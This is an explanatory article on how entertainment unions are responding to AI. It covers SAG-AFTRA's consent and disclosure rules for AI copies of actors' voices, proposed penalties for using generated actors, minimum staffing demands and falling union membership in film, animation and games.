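Actors have more control over copies of themselves. Members of SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, ratified a video game agreement in July 2025 after a strike of almost a year. The agreement requires a studio to disclose how it will use AI to copy an actor's voice or performance and to get the actor's consent. Actors can suspend their consent to the creation of new material during a strike, so that a studio can't keep working with copies of their voices.

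The agreement also raised pay by 15.17% immediately, with 3% raises in November of 2025, 2026 and 2027. It sets no minimum number of actors per game, so a studio can ask one actor to approve a digital copy for several hours of dialogue, or choose another actor if the first refuses. The right to refuse is most useful to actors whose voices players would miss. The agreement does not cover the artists, programmers and testers who make the rest of the game.

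In film and television, SAG-AFTRA reached a tentative agreement with the studios in early May 2026. The two sides had not made its details public when Hannan wrote about it on 26 May. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, had pushed for penalties large enough to cancel what studios save by using generated actors. If a human extra costs $200 a day and a generated one $20, the penalty would have to be at least $180 a day.

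A penalty of that kind would affect staffing without requiring a studio to hire anyone. But it might be too low to deter some producers, because generated actors have other advantages. As Hannan pointed out, they don't get injured, argue with the crew or damage a film's reputation through their private lives.

The 2026 negotiations also raised the cost of American labour. Variety reported in June that the studios were greatly increasing their contributions to workers' health insurance. This benefits workers, but it makes their labour more expensive compared with AI or with labour in countries that provide public healthcare.

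Hannan considers minimum staffing the most effective protection against job losses. The screenwriters won staffing minimums in 2023, and Hannan argued that IATSE, the film crew union that includes the Animation Guild, should demand them in its 2027 negotiations. A minimum would force a studio to keep some of the workers AI could replace, and they could use the time AI saves to improve the work. It would also make cheap productions more expensive, so some might not go ahead or might move abroad.

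Most workers in these industries have no union contract. Unions represented 12.8% of employees in American film and sound recording in 2025, down from 17.8% in 2022, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Animation Guild did not represent Pixar's artists when Variety VIP+ described the guild's contract. In games, 82% of the American respondents to GDC's survey supported unions, but only 10% of respondents belonged to an industry-wide union and 2% to a company one.

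Union membership is growing at some animation companies. Cartoon Brew reported that votes in late December 2025 extended it to remote workers at DreamWorks and production staff at Netflix's animation studio. But a company can still close a unionised studio. Ubisoft shut its studio in Halifax, Canada, and laid off 71 people weeks after they unionised.
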